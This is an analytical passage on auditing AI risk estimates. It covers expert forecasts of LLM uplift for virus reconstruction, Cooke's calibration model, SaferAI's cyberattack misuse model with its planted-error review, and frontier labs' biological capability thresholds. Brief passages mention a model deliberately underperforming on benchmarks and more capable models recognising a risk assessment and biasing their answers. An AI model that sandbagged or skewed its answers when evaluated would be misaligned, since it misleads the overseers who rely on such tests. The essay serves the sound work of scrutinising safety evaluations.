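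A fivefold increase may still be too much. A forecaster who expected a pass after 2030 could have taken a pass in early 2026 as a sign that AI was advancing faster in every respect, and raised the estimate partly for that reason. If AI has not advanced faster in other respects, the increase should be smaller.

The mistake also doesn't show that the panel underrated the danger of an epidemic. A virologist could misjudge the pace of AI and still be right about how hard it is to make and spread a virus. An auditor who multiplied the 1.5% by some factor because the panel's forecast of AI progress was five years late would be correcting an estimate that wasn't tested.

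### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake, overestimating how much LLMs would help novices in the laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, ran a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with the internet alone and others with LLMs as well. Before the results were in, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report median forecasts of 12% without LLMs and 27% with them in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

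The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. The ranking is uncertain because the groups were small, but it does not support the assumption that those who know most about laboratory work are the best judges of what a novice can do in a lab.

Forecasters underestimated LLMs on a written test and overestimated their practical use to novices, possibly because they expected test scores and practical help to rise together. If so, the 1.5% forecast may be too high, because it depends on what passing the test implies about real laboratory work. However, the trial used models from the summer of 2025, and people other than novices might also attempt an attack.

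The same forecasters had put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether deliberate or accidental, at a median of 0.3%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with LLMs and 5% without. This scenario raised the median from 0.3% to 0.7%, so the forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk.

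### Cooke's classical model

One or two checkable forecasts are weak evidence for judging a panel of experts. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a more systematic check called the classical model, which analysts have used for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food-borne disease. In this method, experts answer both the questions under study and calibration questions from the same field, whose answers can be checked.

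For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. In the expert's judgment, the true value has a 5% chance of lying below the first, a 50% chance of lying below the second and a 95% chance of lying below the third. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values for 20 questions should fall into the bins roughly as in the middle column below. The last column shows a less reliable expert.

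| Where the true value falls | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 1 | 4 |
| Between the 5% and 50% quantiles | 9 | 6 |
| Between the 50% and 95% quantiles | 9 | 6 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 1 | 4 |

The test statistic compares the two columns:

T = 2 × sum of [observed × ln(observed / expected)]

= 2 × [4 ln(4/1) + 6 ln(6/9) + 6 ln(6/9) + 4 ln(4/1)] ≈ 12.4

If the expert is well calibrated and the questions are independent, T roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. It has three degrees of freedom because the fourth count is fixed by the other three. The probability of a value at least this large is about 0.006, and this p-value is the expert's calibration score.

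Eight true values fell in the bins outside the expert's 90% intervals, where two would be expected, so the expert was overconfident. Ten of the 20 true values were above the expert's medians and ten were below, so the expert did not lean towards high or low answers. If the questions had been about death tolls and 16 of the true values had exceeded the medians, an auditor would have reason to suspect that the expert underrated severity.

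An expert could avoid this kind of failure by giving very wide intervals. If all 20 true values fell inside them, ten on each side of the median, T would be 4.2, with a respectable p-value of about 0.24. The model therefore also scores how concentrated each expert's answers are, and multiplies that score by the calibration score to set the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Among the rest, an expert with a calibration score of 0.5 counts about 80 times as much as an equally informative expert with a score of 0.006.

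Analysts then combine the experts' full probability distributions. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that the average of the experts' medians was 533, while the true number was 200. The medians of the combined distributions were close to 200, with or without performance weights. Adding more experts to a simple average may not help, because very large errors are common. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, uses simulations to show that averages of forecasts with such errors may never converge.

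*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a warning by Bolger and Rowe that ten questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated.

The questions should also be independent, but often aren't. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that one shared surprise can push many true values into the same bins and make a well-calibrated expert score badly. In three studies he examined, 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the 20 questions in the example were worth 12 independent ones, the simplest correction would multiply T by 12/20. That gives about 7.5 and a p-value of 0.06, so the evidence of overconfidence would be much weaker.

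Forecasts about AI are especially prone to this problem. The institute's panel probably predicted dates that were too late for both the virology test and the long questions, but faster AI progress than expected could explain both errors. An auditor should therefore count them as little more than one mistake.

### Whether good scores carry over

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate (well calibrated). It is harder to establish whether experts' scores on calibration questions help predict their accuracy on other questions, because analysts rarely learn the answers to the questions of interest.

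Cooke and a colleague tested the model on 45 early studies, but they scored the weighted panels on the same questions they had used to set the weights, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out. Later researchers set the weights with some of the questions and scored the panels on the rest, with mixed results. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes a test by Clemen in which performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in one analysis and none in a larger one.

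Colson and Cooke's own analysis used 33 newer studies. They set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and scored the panels on the rest, and performance weights did better in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would have a probability of 0.001. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the comparison to 49 studies, including these 33, and performance weights did better in 42. They also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel. The shuffled panels did not reproduce the real differences between experts, which suggests that some experts consistently perform better than others.

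The performance-weighted panels won because their distributions were narrower. On the held-back questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equally weighted panels and 0.5 for a perfectly calibrated assessor. An auditor who mainly fears overconfidence would therefore have less reason to prefer them, despite the 42 wins. Cooke, who invented the model, also co-wrote both favourable analyses.

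The held-back questions also came from the same sets as the ones that determined the weights. Experts who can estimate contamination in beef may have no special ability to tell a 0.3% risk of an epidemic from a 1.5% risk. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the 15 people who did best on 12 questions with known answers gave a median of 0.18% for the outbreak, against 0.3% for everyone. But these 15 still disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70.

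Ten years without such an epidemic would also do little to show whether the annual risk is 0.3% or 1.5%, since that outcome is only 1.13 times as likely at the lower risk.

### A spread of points instead of one label

A panel can give more information about severity if it estimates the probability of several levels of harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to do this. For each risk in their own area of expertise, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

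The experts rated 24 AI risks under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
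|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five risks remained above 10%, and all 24 were still above 5%.

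The average severities in the table differ by only 0.05, and all five risks would probably get the same rating on a five-level scale. Yet the experts thought a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 1.7 times as likely as one from false information, a difference that a single label would have hidden.

The same thing can happen with two experts. Suppose the first puts 80 points on the middle level and ten on each level next to it. The second puts 30 on the middle level, 15 on each level next to it, and 20 on each extreme. Both have an average of exactly 3 and consider the middle level the most likely. If asked for only one label, they would appear to agree, although the second sees a 20% chance of catastrophe and the first sees none. An auditor who has the points can ask the second expert what scenario the 20 points on catastrophe represent, and ask the first what rules it out.

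Averaging the panel's answers can hide disagreement among the experts. An average of 21.5% could mean that everyone said about 21.5%, or that a quarter said 80% and the rest said 2%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the extremes, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities and AI misalignment (systems pursuing goals people did not intend). They published their data, so an auditor can see the individual answers behind each average.

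Unlike labels, points also allow arithmetic. The averages imply that at least two of the 24 risks should be expected to reach the catastrophic level by 2030, since 18 × 10% + 6 × 5% = 2.1. This holds even if the catastrophes tend to occur together, although one event could count under several risks. If none has happened by 2030, that will be some evidence of overrating, but only weak evidence if the risks are closely linked, because the probability of no catastrophe could then be as high as 78.5%.

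The ratings may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, because the researchers raised the threshold for catastrophe after a pilot and left the level below unchanged. An expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to round it up or down.

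The broad definition of catastrophe also rules out a direct comparison with the epidemic forecasts, because a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count towards the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Over five years, the annual epidemic risks of 0.3% and 1.5% add up to about 1.5% and 7%, well below that 21%.

### Agreement after discussion

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The method can remove disagreements that come from misread definitions, like the one over "catastrophic rupture" at the ammonia plant. It also gives experts a reason to move their answers towards the group's even if they have learned nothing new about the risk.

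Once they have seen one another's answers, their agreement is no longer independent confirmation. If n experts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent experts. The number who rated each risk in the Delphi study ranged from 34 to 163. With a correlation of 0.2, which is purely illustrative, 163 experts would be worth about five independent ones, and no number of additional experts could raise that above five. Discussion can also add to the errors that experts already share.

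In Parry and colleagues' survey, the forecasts of an outbreak also moved much closer together in the second round. By then the participants had seen both the trial results and one another's forecasts, so the convergence may be due partly to the trial results and partly to imitation. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing the trial results to the whole panel and the other participants' forecasts to only half of it.

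## A cyber misuse model tested with deliberately false estimates

Each epidemic forecaster gave a single probability for a long chain of events, so an auditor who disagreed could not tell which event the forecaster had misjudged. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, divides a cyberattack into steps and estimates each one separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, along with a small test in which they gave a reviewer false estimates to see whether he would notice.

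### How the model works

The method has six steps.

1. Choose scenarios. Analysts combine types of attacker, target and method of attack, and keep the most important combinations.
2. Define the parameters of each scenario: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.
3. Estimate the parameters without AI, using past incidents, published statistics and the advice of specialists.
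4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, usually benchmark tasks ranked by difficulty.
5. Estimate the uplift. Experts judge what each parameter would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Simulate the result. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the damage each time.

The analysts split the probability of success further, using ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods from the research organisation MITRE. In a ransomware attack, for example, criminals have to enter a network, run malicious code, gain an administrator's rights and copy files. The analysts assume that an attack fails if any step fails. They estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the previous step has worked, and multiply the results. The expected damage is then

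expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

The table shows a made-up example.

| Parameter | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 20 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 7.5% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected annual damage | $20 million | $45 million |

AI multiplies the expected damage by 2.25. Suppose the analysts based the $200,000 on typical attacks, but one success in 1,000 costs $1 billion. The average damage per success without AI is then 0.999 × $200,000 + 0.001 × $1 billion, or about $1.2 million. That is six times the estimate, so the expected annual damage is about $120 million instead of $20 million.

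If the damage estimate with AI is also six times too low, the true total with AI is $270 million, and the ratio is still 2.25. An auditor who checked only the ratio would not discover that the analysts had underrated severity. The ratio changes only if the error differs between the two columns. For example, analysts who missed the rise from $200,000 to $250,000 would have put the ratio at 1.8.

The method is known to handle rare, very damaging attacks poorly. Experts give a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values for the average damage, so the range reflects their uncertainty about that average, not how much damage varies between attacks. Murray and colleagues think this probably makes the estimated total too low when a few extreme attacks cause much of the harm, and they recommend modelling such attacks separately.

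### Results for nine kinds of attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to state espionage against a weapons manufacturer. It measures harm only in dollars, although it notes that an attack on critical infrastructure could also kill people.

Their indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. The best results they used for AI available in October 2025 were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. With AI at that level, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and it increased the most for amateur phishing. For a hypothetical model that could solve every task, the estimates were higher still. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

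The expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason was a belief that the AI of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other was a side effect of how the simulation handles ranges. For quantities such as ransoms, it uses a distribution whose average is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

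Suppose a ransom without AI could be from $0.5 million to $7 million and is most likely $1 million. The average is (0.5 + 4 × 1 + 7) / 6, or about $1.9 million. An estimator puts the ransom with AI between $0.8 million and $1.4 million, most likely $1.1 million, which is also the average. The most likely ransom has gone up by 10%, but the average has gone down by 43% because the new range is narrower. If AI seems to reduce a risk, an auditor should compare the ranges before looking for a reason in how attackers behave.

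The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to make the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios. Human experts assessed only the remaining one, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten parameters at each of five levels of AI ability, and then revise them after a discussion.

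### Three false estimates among twelve

Calibration questions test how well experts make estimates, whereas a planted-error test like SaferAI's shows how well they check estimates made by others.

Murray and colleagues ran their test on the estimates without AI. They sent one cybersecurity expert a ransomware scenario with 12 probabilities, after falsifying three of them and rewriting the reasons to match. They told him that the scenario might contain falsified values, but not which ones or how many. The ranges in brackets are the team's 90% intervals, except for the one the expert suggested.

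| Step of the attack | Original | False | Expert's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution: running malicious code | 50% (20–90%) | 85% (60–95%) | "Probably a little high"; perhaps 60% (40–80%) |
| Privilege escalation: gaining an administrator's rights | 70% (25–90%) | 90% (50–98%) | "A little high, too" |
| Collection: gathering the victim's files | 90% (75–95%) | 25% (10–40%) | Not "a significant blocker" |

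The false reasons were plausible. For execution, the original and false versions both used the statistic that 6% of a security company's alerts concerned suspicious scripts, but the false version treated the low figure as a sign that such scripts are hard to detect. For collection, the false version's reason was that cloud storage keeps logs that would expose the theft. The expert replied that logs help only if someone reviews them or sets up alerts, and that stealing about 60% of the files is often enough for extortion.

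Two of the false estimates were too high, by factors of 1.7 and 1.3, and one was too low, by a factor of 3.6. Together they would have made the probability of a successful attack about 39% too low, because 1.7 × 1.29 × 0.28 ≈ 0.61. If the expert had corrected only the two high estimates, the probability would have been too low by a factor of 3.6. A reviewer who corrects most of the errors can therefore make the overall estimate less accurate.

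He challenged all three, and Murray and colleagues conclude that their review process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. But three errors are too few to show this. If a reviewer detects each error independently with probability p, the chance of detecting all three is p³. The lowest detection rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

p³ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37

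An expert who usually misses more than six errors in ten could therefore have produced the same result. The expert in the test also knew there might be errors, which probably made him more suspicious than in an ordinary review.

One of the three detections is also doubtful. The team counted a comment as a detection if it suggested that the expert's view was closer to the original estimate than to the false one. For privilege escalation, the midpoint is 80%, so an expert who calls 90% "a little high" might have 85% in mind, which is closer to the false estimate. With only two clear detections out of three, the lowest detection rate compatible with the results falls to about 14%.

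The published log contains his comments on the three false estimates but none on the nine true ones, so readers cannot tell whether he challenged those too. This matters because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted error. If he had picked k of the 12 estimates at random to challenge, the chance of including all three false ones would have been

k(k − 1)(k − 2) / (12 × 11 × 10)

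For three challenges, that is one in 220, which would be impressive. For nine, it is 38%.

The "true" estimates may also be wrong. The team had marked the evidence for all three originals as weak, so the test shows only that the expert's views were closer to the team's estimates than to the false ones, not that the expert or the team was accurate. His suggestion of 60% for execution lies between the original estimate and the false 85%. That could be his independent opinion, or the false number may have pulled his estimate upwards. Murray and colleagues recognise that seeing a finished model may influence reviewers, and suggest that several experts could build their own models and then look for a consensus.

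All the planted errors were in probabilities, which is the main limitation for an audit of severity. A probability estimate of 50% can be too low by at most a factor of two, but a damage estimate can be too low by a factor of a hundred without looking impossible.

### A stronger planted-error test

A more informative test could involve ten reviewers, each of whom checks 12 probabilities and 12 estimates of damage. Eight of the 24 would be false, one for each combination of type (probability or damage), direction (upward or downward) and size (small or large). Small errors in damage could be a factor of two, and large ones a factor of ten. Multiplying a probability of 50% by ten would take it above 100%, so for probabilities the organisers could multiply or divide the odds by these factors instead. This would raise 50% to 67% or 91%, or lower it to 33% or 9%.

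The ten reviewers would then see 80 false estimates, ten of each kind. If they caught all ten large underestimates of damage, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the detection rate for that kind of error would be 0.05^(1/10), or about 74%. Because each reviewer's answers are not fully independent, the overall results would be less certain than those from 80 independent trials.

Different reviewers should receive different false estimates, so that each item has its true estimate in some copies and a false one in others. The organisers could then compare how often reviewers challenge the true and false versions of the same item. Reviewers who challenge 80% of the false estimates and 20% of the true ones are finding errors, but if they also challenge 70% of the true ones, they are mostly objecting to everything. Every reviewer should also have to give their own estimate, so that the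 organisers know how far off a reviewer thinks a number is when they call it "a little high". Some reviewers could give theirs before seeing the team's estimate, so that the organisers can measure how much it influences the others.

The organisers could also delete a step or a whole scenario and see whether anyone asks for it. An omission may be harder to notice than a wrong number, because the reviewer has nothing to object to.

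### Checks on parts of the model

Even a good reviewer can share the team's mistakes. Jackson and colleagues, a group of 11 that includes Murray and three others from SaferAI, propose several other checks.

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when analysts vary an input. In SaferAI's model, doubling any of the four main parameters doubles the expected damage, so the parameter with the widest plausible range has the most influence. In the made-up example, varying the probability of success without AI from 3% to 8% puts the annual damage between $12 million and $32 million. Varying the damage per success from $50,000 to $1 million puts the annual damage between $5 million and $100 million, so an auditor should examine the estimate of damage per success first. In the nine real scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that all four parameters contributed about equally to the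 uncertainty.

This analysis explores only the ranges that the experts provide. If billion-dollar attacks raise the average damage to $1.2 million, the true value lies outside the range above and the analysis won't test it. Analysts who vary one input at a time can also miss errors that occur together. If evaluators fail to get the best performance out of an AI model, or the model deliberately performs badly, its benchmark scores will be too low, and every uplift estimate that depends on them could be too low as well.

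Another check is whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. Analysts can use Shapley values, a method of dividing a result among the factors that contributed to it. When every parameter stays the same or rises, the formula in SaferAI's model simplifies to

share of the increase = ln(increase in the parameter) / ln(increase in the total)

In the example, the probability of success rises by a factor of 1.5 and the total by 2.25, so the probability of success accounts for ln(1.5) / ln(2.25) = 50% of the increase. Damage accounts for 28%, the number of attackers for 22% and the number of attempts for none. If a second group of experts produced the same ranking, that would be evidence that the model is consistent, but not that its severity estimate is right. The sixfold underestimate of damage would leave all four shares unchanged, because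 it cancels out when analysts divide the figure with AI by the figure without it.

Jackson and colleagues also recommend keeping several models with different structures. If two models give different estimates of annual damage but both show one defence preventing more of it than another, a company can choose that defence without knowing which estimate is right. If the models also rank the defences differently, analysts can look for the assumption that causes the difference. Comparing models can miss errors they share, as when the ammonia modellers in one trial agreed on a wrong answer. Cyber models are likely to share some errors, because attackers publish little about their failures and victims often keep quiet, so every team has much the same public data.

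Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well, and Jackson and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI risk. These weights depend on a record of outcomes. Where no record exists, analysts would have to base the weights on easier tasks whose answers can be checked, much as Cooke's classical model does for experts.

Researchers could partially validate the model by running a trial in which novice hackers attempt one step of an attack with or without AI, then comparing the difference with the model's estimate for that step. This could expose an exaggerated uplift, but it may miss small errors that compound. If each of 12 probabilities were 5% too high, their product would be about 80% too high, but researchers would need thousands of participants to detect a 5% error in any one of them. Trials also stop before anyone suffers a loss, so they cannot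 test the model's estimate of damage per successful attack.

Real attacks might provide a check on the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues expect some ransomware attacks to become so much more common once AI can solve all of BountyBench that security companies would notice. If no increase appeared, that would count against the model. An increase would be harder to interpret, because AI, criminals' methods and defences all change at the same time.

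Finally, analysts can keep a register of each assumption, with the evidence for it and their confidence in it, and review the entries when something relevant changes. For example, Murray and colleagues note that the criminal group Cl0p used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, but increasingly only steals them. With a register, analysts could find the estimates that depend on the older method. The register would miss any assumption that analysts didn't realise they were making, and the assumptions it lists could still be wrong.

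### Attacks that nobody modelled

None of these checks reliably finds a missing scenario. Murray and colleagues' categories could produce 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, and SaferAI modelled nine scenarios. The team favoured attacks that have been common, arguing that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That argument becomes weaker over longer periods.

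The method also works poorly for attacks that do not happen yet. If no amateurs currently attack uranium-processing equipment, the number of attackers without AI is zero. Multiplying zero by any uplift gives zero, so analysts would have to estimate the number of attackers with AI directly.

Analysts can also miss routes within a scenario. Suppose attackers can enter a network by two independent routes, which work 30% and 20% of the time, and can try both. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. If there is a third route, also independent, that works 25% of the time, the true figure is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 58%. The formula can include a term for unidentified routes, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity.

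These omissions all make the estimated risk too low, but other simplifications raise it. The team assumed that attackers have full use of the AI model, with no working safeguards, and did not model how defenders would respond. The total is a reliable minimum only if the risk from the modelled scenarios is not overestimated. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a minimum may be good enough for deciding which defences to fund first. A regulator who wants to know whether a risk is below a legal limit needs an upper estimate.

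### Language models as estimators

Modelling more scenarios would require many more estimates, and few people know enough about both AI and cyberattacks to make them, so SaferAI tried using a language model. The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five fictional identities, each with a different background in cybersecurity, and asked for a best guess, a range and reasons.

In the one scenario that people also assessed, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. The formula multiplies three such quantities, so if all three were 70% lower, their product would be about 1/37 of the human figure (0.3³). The actual difference in the estimated increase in risk was smaller, but could still exceed a factor of ten.

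The human experts and the language model therefore agreed well on the parameters that leave the least room for disagreement. Both started from the same estimates for the case without AI, and a probability that starts at 70% can rise by only 30 percentage points. They agreed much less on severity, which has no such ceiling. If the human experts were right, the results for the other eight scenarios may also be too low.

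The human estimates are not a reliable standard either. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently because they overlooked that estimate. Some experts whose answers were far from the group's gave wide ranges, as they should if they were unsure, but others did not. Murray and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which the language model agreed closely with only one of two groups of human experts.

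The researchers also tested whether the language model's estimates were consistent. The estimates changed sensibly when the researchers described a stronger attacker or a better-defended target, and they were similar for two benchmarks of similar skills. But in the full study, the model sometimes gave a lower uplift for AI that could solve a harder task, even though such AI could also solve the easier ones. The five identities also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but their agreement is poor evidence of accuracy because they all came from the same model. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the formula for panels of experts would make them worth about 1.1 independent estimators.

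Using a language model to estimate how dangerous language models are is also circular. If its training data led it to underestimate what AI can do for criminals, the same error would affect every scenario it assessed. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable models may recognise when they are part of a risk assessment and bias their answers. They would still use language models, because there are too few human experts to replace them, but they call for more testing and human oversight. Comparing models from different developers would help find errors specific to one model, but not errors the models share because their training data is similar.

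SaferAI had one cybersecurity expert review all the language model's estimates of uplift for implausible values. But the method requires thousands of estimates across the nine scenarios, while the reviewer in the planted-error test had only 12 to check and knew that some might be false. Repeating that test on the language model's estimates, with errors planted in the damage estimates as well as the probabilities, would show how well such a review catches false estimates.

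## Biological misuse ratings and laboratory trials

SaferAI made damage one of the inputs to its model, where a reviewer could question it. Developers of frontier AI instead decide in advance how much harm from a biological attack would count as severe, define an ability that could lead to that much harm, and test whether each new AI model has that ability. An auditor therefore has to check both whether the AI model has the ability and whether the ability would lead to harm on that scale.

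### Harm written into a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. Anthropic also has two, CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, gives the definition of CB-1. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* paraphrases the CB-2 definition that took effect in May 2026.

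| Threshold | Who gets help | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can work alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a biological threat without human help |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Obtaining and using known weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
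| Anthropic, CB-2 | Teams that lack world-leading specialists | Developing new weapons from start to finish |

OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was revising the framework in August 2026.

OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns the likelihood of attacks, although it is easy to mistake for a severity level. OpenAI's concern at this level is that terrorists would attack more often with known weapons, so a model can cross the threshold without making any single attack deadlier. Only "Critical" involves a worse kind of attack, which OpenAI thinks could kill millions.

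OpenAI tracks an ability only if there is a plausible path from it to severe harm. The harm must also be new in some respect compared with what was possible with existing tools, such as those of 2021. It could be new in respects such as its scale, its cost or the kind of attacker who could cause it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, approves the description of that path and later reviews each model's test results.

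A plausible path to severe harm can still be unlikely. Suppose tests suggest that 20% of novices could do the laboratory work with a model's help. If half of them could get the materials and equipment, and one in ten finished projects killed thousands of people, each attempt would have a 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1% chance of severe harm. If only one in a thousand finished projects did so, the chance would be 0.01%. The test score and the rating would be the same in both cases. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* calls access to laboratories and sensitive materials a barrier, though not an absolute one, and an auditor would want an estimate of how many people could get past it.

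OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools of 2021, a fixed baseline that keeps small increases from accumulating unnoticed. If evaluators compared each new model only with the previous one, ten models in a row could each raise a novice's chance of success by a relative 20% without any single increase seeming important. Together, they would multiply that chance by 1.2¹⁰, or about six.

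The framework is weaker on chemical weapons. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological attacks could be more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. A model with unusual skill in chemistry could therefore get too low a rating.

### A precautionary rating for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway, as a precaution, and turned on the safeguards for that level. Anthropic made a similar choice that year for Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company applied stricter safeguards because its tests could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help.

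Whether such a precaution is reasonable depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that leaving out necessary safeguards would cost 50 times as much as adding unnecessary ones, and that the safeguards work. If p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, adding them is worthwhile when

p × 50 > (1 − p) × 1, so p > 1/51, or about 2%

With a cost ratio of 5, p would have to exceed about 17%. "We cannot rule it out" could mean a p of 2% or 40%, so an auditor should ask the developer for its estimates of p and both costs.

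The system card also describes the High threshold differently from the framework. Under the framework, the model has to help novices create known threats, while under the card it has to help them create "severe biological harm". A novice could create a known threat without hurting anyone, so the card's version is harder to meet and includes part of the step from creating a threat to causing harm. An auditor should find out which version the evaluators used.

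OpenAI tested versions of the model that it had trained not to refuse, and tried different prompts and supporting software to get the best performance. It still regards the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may find better methods. The tests could also have made the model look more dangerous than it was, because a model that can browse may find the answers online. If it can solve 50 of 100 problems and looks up the answers to 20 more, it scores 70%, but it could not look up the answer to a criminal's new problem. Where this was a concern, OpenAI plotted only the results of models without browsing.

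OpenAI also warns that its margins of error may be too narrow for small tests, because they reflect variation between a model's attempts at the same question but not all the variation between questions. Suppose a model always answers seven of ten questions correctly and always fails the other three. Its score never changes, so OpenAI's method would give a margin of error of zero. But if the ten questions were drawn at random from a larger set, the model's score on the whole set could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

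Low scores alone would have been weak grounds for removing the precautionary rating, because OpenAI treats them as a lower bound. The framework does, though, let the Safety Advisory Group find that a model has not crossed a threshold if its automated test scores stay below preset levels. A large trial in which novices gained little from the model would have been better evidence for removing the rating. Definitive proof that the model helped novices would have changed the reason for the rating but not its level, which was already High.

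### Anthropic's findings on new weapons

Ruling out a threshold becomes harder as models improve. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

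In May 2026, Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2, saying the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier definition covered significant help to attackers such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". According to ConductAtlas, under the new definition a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. ConductAtlas adds that Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a substantive change.

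Anthropic applied the new definition the following month in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

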